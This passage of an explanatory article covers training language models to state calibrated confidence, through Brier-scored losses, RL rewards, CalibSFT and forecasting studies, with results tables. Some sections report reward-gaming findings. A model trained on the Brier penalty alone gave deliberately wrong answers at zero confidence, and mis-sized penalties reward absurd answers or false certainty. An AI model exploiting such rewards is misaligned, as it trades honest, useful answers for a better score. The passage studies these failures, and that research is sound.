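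Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right and that the model states a confidence c. A scoring rule turns c and the outcome into a reward. The rule is proper if the expected reward is highest when c equals p. The Brier rule pays −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²
= −p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The first term on the second line does not depend on c, and the second term is zero only when c = p. For an answer that is 65% likely to be right, the average penalty is 0.2275 for stating 65% and 0.3175 for stating 95%.

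A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has an expected value equal to the probability that the answer is right, whatever confidence the model states, so it gives the model no incentive to state an honest probability.

Some penalties that look sensible are worse than no penalty. If training penalizes the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence c and the outcome (1 or 0), instead of the squared difference, the expected loss at p = 0.65 is 0.65 − 0.30c. This loss is lowest at c = 1, so the penalty would teach the model to report a 65% chance as a certain "yes".

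### Scoring every confidence value at once

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier rule to token probabilities. The model answers a question and then writes a confidence from a fixed set of values, 0 to 100 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0 to 9 for Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. Before it writes the number, the software reads the token probability of every value in the set and rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. The loss is

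Σ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

where qᵢ is the probability of writing the value i, N is the top of the scale, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After a wrong answer, 99 on the percentage scale carries a penalty of 0.98 and 5 a penalty of 0.0025, so training moves probability from 99 toward 5. Right answers push the other way. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the permitted value closest to p.

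The training data were 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. The model answered each question once, and nobody had to supply a target confidence. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The researchers then tested the models on HotpotQA and on four unfamiliar question sets covering math, trivia, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions.

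| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

The higher AUROC means that the models learned to separate right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, in addition to lowering their ratings. However, Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it had trained on. Training Llama on math problems instead gave it an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, rather than 0.04. Accuracy also fell in several cases, such as from 68% to 62% for Ministral on implicit reasoning, although Ministral's accuracy rose on common misconceptions.

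Using a finer scale made little difference. Llama's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.738 with the 0 to 100 scale and 0.725 with the 0 to 9 scale.

Much of the necessary information was probably in the model already. Li and colleagues also trained a linear layer to read the final activations of an unchanged Llama. Across all five sets, that layer had an average AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.592 for Llama's original stated confidence and 0.674 for ConfTuner. The linear layer therefore achieved more than three-quarters of ConfTuner's gain without changing the model, which fits the earlier evidence that models' outputs often omit information contained in their activations.

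### Adding confidence to the correctness reward

Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 80%, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64. If a model states its true probability p, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability and stating that probability.

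Training with the Brier penalty alone would reward a model for giving deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 65% chance of being right, stated with 65% confidence, would receive an average penalty of 0.2275, while an absurd answer stated with 0% confidence would receive none. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero while its expected calibration error (ECE) was a perfect 0.

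The size of the penalty matters too. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a version with double the Brier penalty. The expected reward for an honest answer is then p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so on hard questions a model can get a higher reward by giving an absurd answer. After this training, Qwen2.5-3B answered 10% of the hardest HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 21% after training for correctness alone. It got almost no answers right on one set of math problems, but its accuracy hardly changed on another.

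Kalai and colleagues proposed a threshold rule for benchmarks, and Tan and colleagues show that averaging it over many thresholds gives a proper reward. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the average is exactly Damani's reward, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source material. They removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so the strength of the evidence varied. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence. The table also shows averages for six unfamiliar tests.

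| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar tests | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training for correctness alone, nearly all the ratings were between 90% and 100%. With the Brier penalty, they covered the whole scale, with many between 40% and 80%. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, and the ratings distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than after training for correctness alone. On unfamiliar tests, however, the model was still overconfident and sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

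The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

A separate classifier is a strong alternative. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. On math problems, the classifier's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the confidence stated by the Brier-trained model. The classifier did less well on unfamiliar tests, and using it requires running two models.

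The method also worked less well on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with the Brier penalty and 0.36 without it, and its AUROC was only 0.58.

### Confidence values that training never tries

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* proposes an explanation for these weak results. A confidence prior is the distribution of confidence ratings that a model gives before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that three recent open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, and gave wrong answers high ratings too. Reinforcement learning can reward only the ratings a model outputs, so a model that never writes "30%" cannot learn that this rating would get a higher reward.

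For each possible value, the push that training gives is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where πᵢ is the probability of writing the value, uᵢ is its expected reward, and ū is the model's current average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99 of 100 attempts and "30%" in the other. The push toward "30%" is about 0.004. If the model wrote each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

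Wang and colleagues observed this narrow range of values when they trained Qwen3-8B on math with Damani's reward. On average, eight attempts at a question produced at most about five distinct confidence ratings. After training, the model's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard math test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

AUROC did not rise during this training, but in the final tests it averaged 0.82 on math, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. The confidence prior therefore makes better discrimination harder but does not prevent it.

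Their fix, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model first answers each question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The researchers replaced the model's stated confidence with this target and selected equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from those with right answers.

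The table compares Damani's reward with and without this first stage, on averages over eight math tests and eight tests of other kinds.

| Tests and training | Distinct ratings per test | Share of the three commonest | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, reward only | 16 | 68% | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Math, CalibSFT first | 87 | 21% | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Other, reward only | 19 | 66% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
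| Other, CalibSFT first | 95 | 10% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The number of distinct ratings grew about fivefold, but discrimination improved much less. Most of the additional values probably reflect false precision, because CalibSFT followed by the reward gave the same AUROCs to two decimal places when Wang and colleagues allowed only multiples of five. Applying CalibSFT before C3RL, a method that uses a scale from 0 to 9, raised the average number of distinct values only from 8.5 to 10, but it raised AUROC on math from 0.68 to 0.80. Discrimination can therefore depend far more on how well a model assigns its values than on how many it uses.

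CalibSFT without reinforcement learning mostly lowered confidence on unfamiliar tasks. ECE on the non-math tests fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. On an easy math test where the model was right about 95% of the time, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31, probably because the balanced training set contained as many low targets as high ones, which is too many low targets for easy questions. Reinforcement learning then brought ECE on that test back to 0.03.

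Another approach, DCPO, trains the answer and the confidence separately because training for accuracy can conflict with training for calibration, as described in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. In Wang and colleagues' math tests, DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than Damani's reward (0.12 compared with 0.14) but also a lower AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.82). CalibSFT improved both measures for DCPO as well.

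### A planned failure and a later rescue

Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that he would otherwise estimate from ten sampled answers. He pre-registered the study, filing the procedure and the rule for judging success before he collected the results. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he sampled ten answers and set a target confidence, from 5% if none was right to 95% if all were. He then trained the model to write its most common answer followed by the target confidence.

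The plan restricted training to the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. But this removed nearly all the low confidence targets. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, and the model learned to write that number. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. These results met the pre-registered criterion for stopping.

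Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 he had obtained from the entropy of the first token. As a control, he trained another copy with the targets shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the answer format cannot explain the improvement.

The rescued model separated right answers from wrong ones much better, but its ratings were hardly graded. It rated 494 answers at 5% and 498 at 95%. About 22% of the first group and 77% of the second were right, so both ratings were too extreme, by about 17 and 18 points. The nearly all-or-nothing split described earlier gave most training questions one of the two extreme targets, which probably taught the model to use those targets as labels for "wrong" and "right".

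The rescue is weaker evidence than a planned success because Cacioli chose the change after seeing the failure and tested it on the same questions. A researcher who keeps revising a method can find a version that works on one test by luck. The shuffled control and the size of the effect make luck unlikely here, but he used only one model and one random seed. Accuracy also remained about 50%, so the training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence.

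The explanation for the failure has some independent support. When Wang and colleagues trained confidence only on right answers, ECE on math was 0.17 instead of 0.14 and AUROC was 0.78 instead of 0.80. The effect was smaller in their case, perhaps because their confidence targets for right answers still ranged from just above 50% to 100%.

### Forecasting and larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but forecasting provides some evidence from larger ones. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast events, using the events' eventual outcomes as the answer key and a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. The trained model had a better Brier score and ECE than Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large. It also beat the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B. The paper attributes the improvement to the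 training objective, but Qwen3-235B had no equivalent training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of practice at forecasting.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several proper scoring rules, all of which improved the Brier score and ECE. Training also moved the forecasts toward low probabilities. If most of the events did not happen, this shift may account for part of the improvement. But the model trained on the Brier rule also had the best AUROC, which a uniform shift would not explain.

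The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matched larger frontier models in accuracy and was better calibrated. It treats this result as suggestive and recommends a comparison, with the same data, model and computing budget, between training with proper scoring rules and using a separate program to correct the model's probabilities.

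None of these studies trained a leading commercial model. Such models can still cluster their ratings near the top of the scale, as GPT-5.6-sol did in the audit of financial questions.

The methods also need a right answer for each training question. For a case like the nine-day drip, a developer could in principle ask the model for the probability that an adjuster would say "sudden", pick an adjuster at random, and score the model against that adjuster's label. Under the Brier rule, the expected reward would be highest when the stated probability equals the share of adjusters who say "sudden", so if 53 of 100 did, the best answer would be 53%. Tan and colleagues leave training on questions with several possible correct answers to future work.
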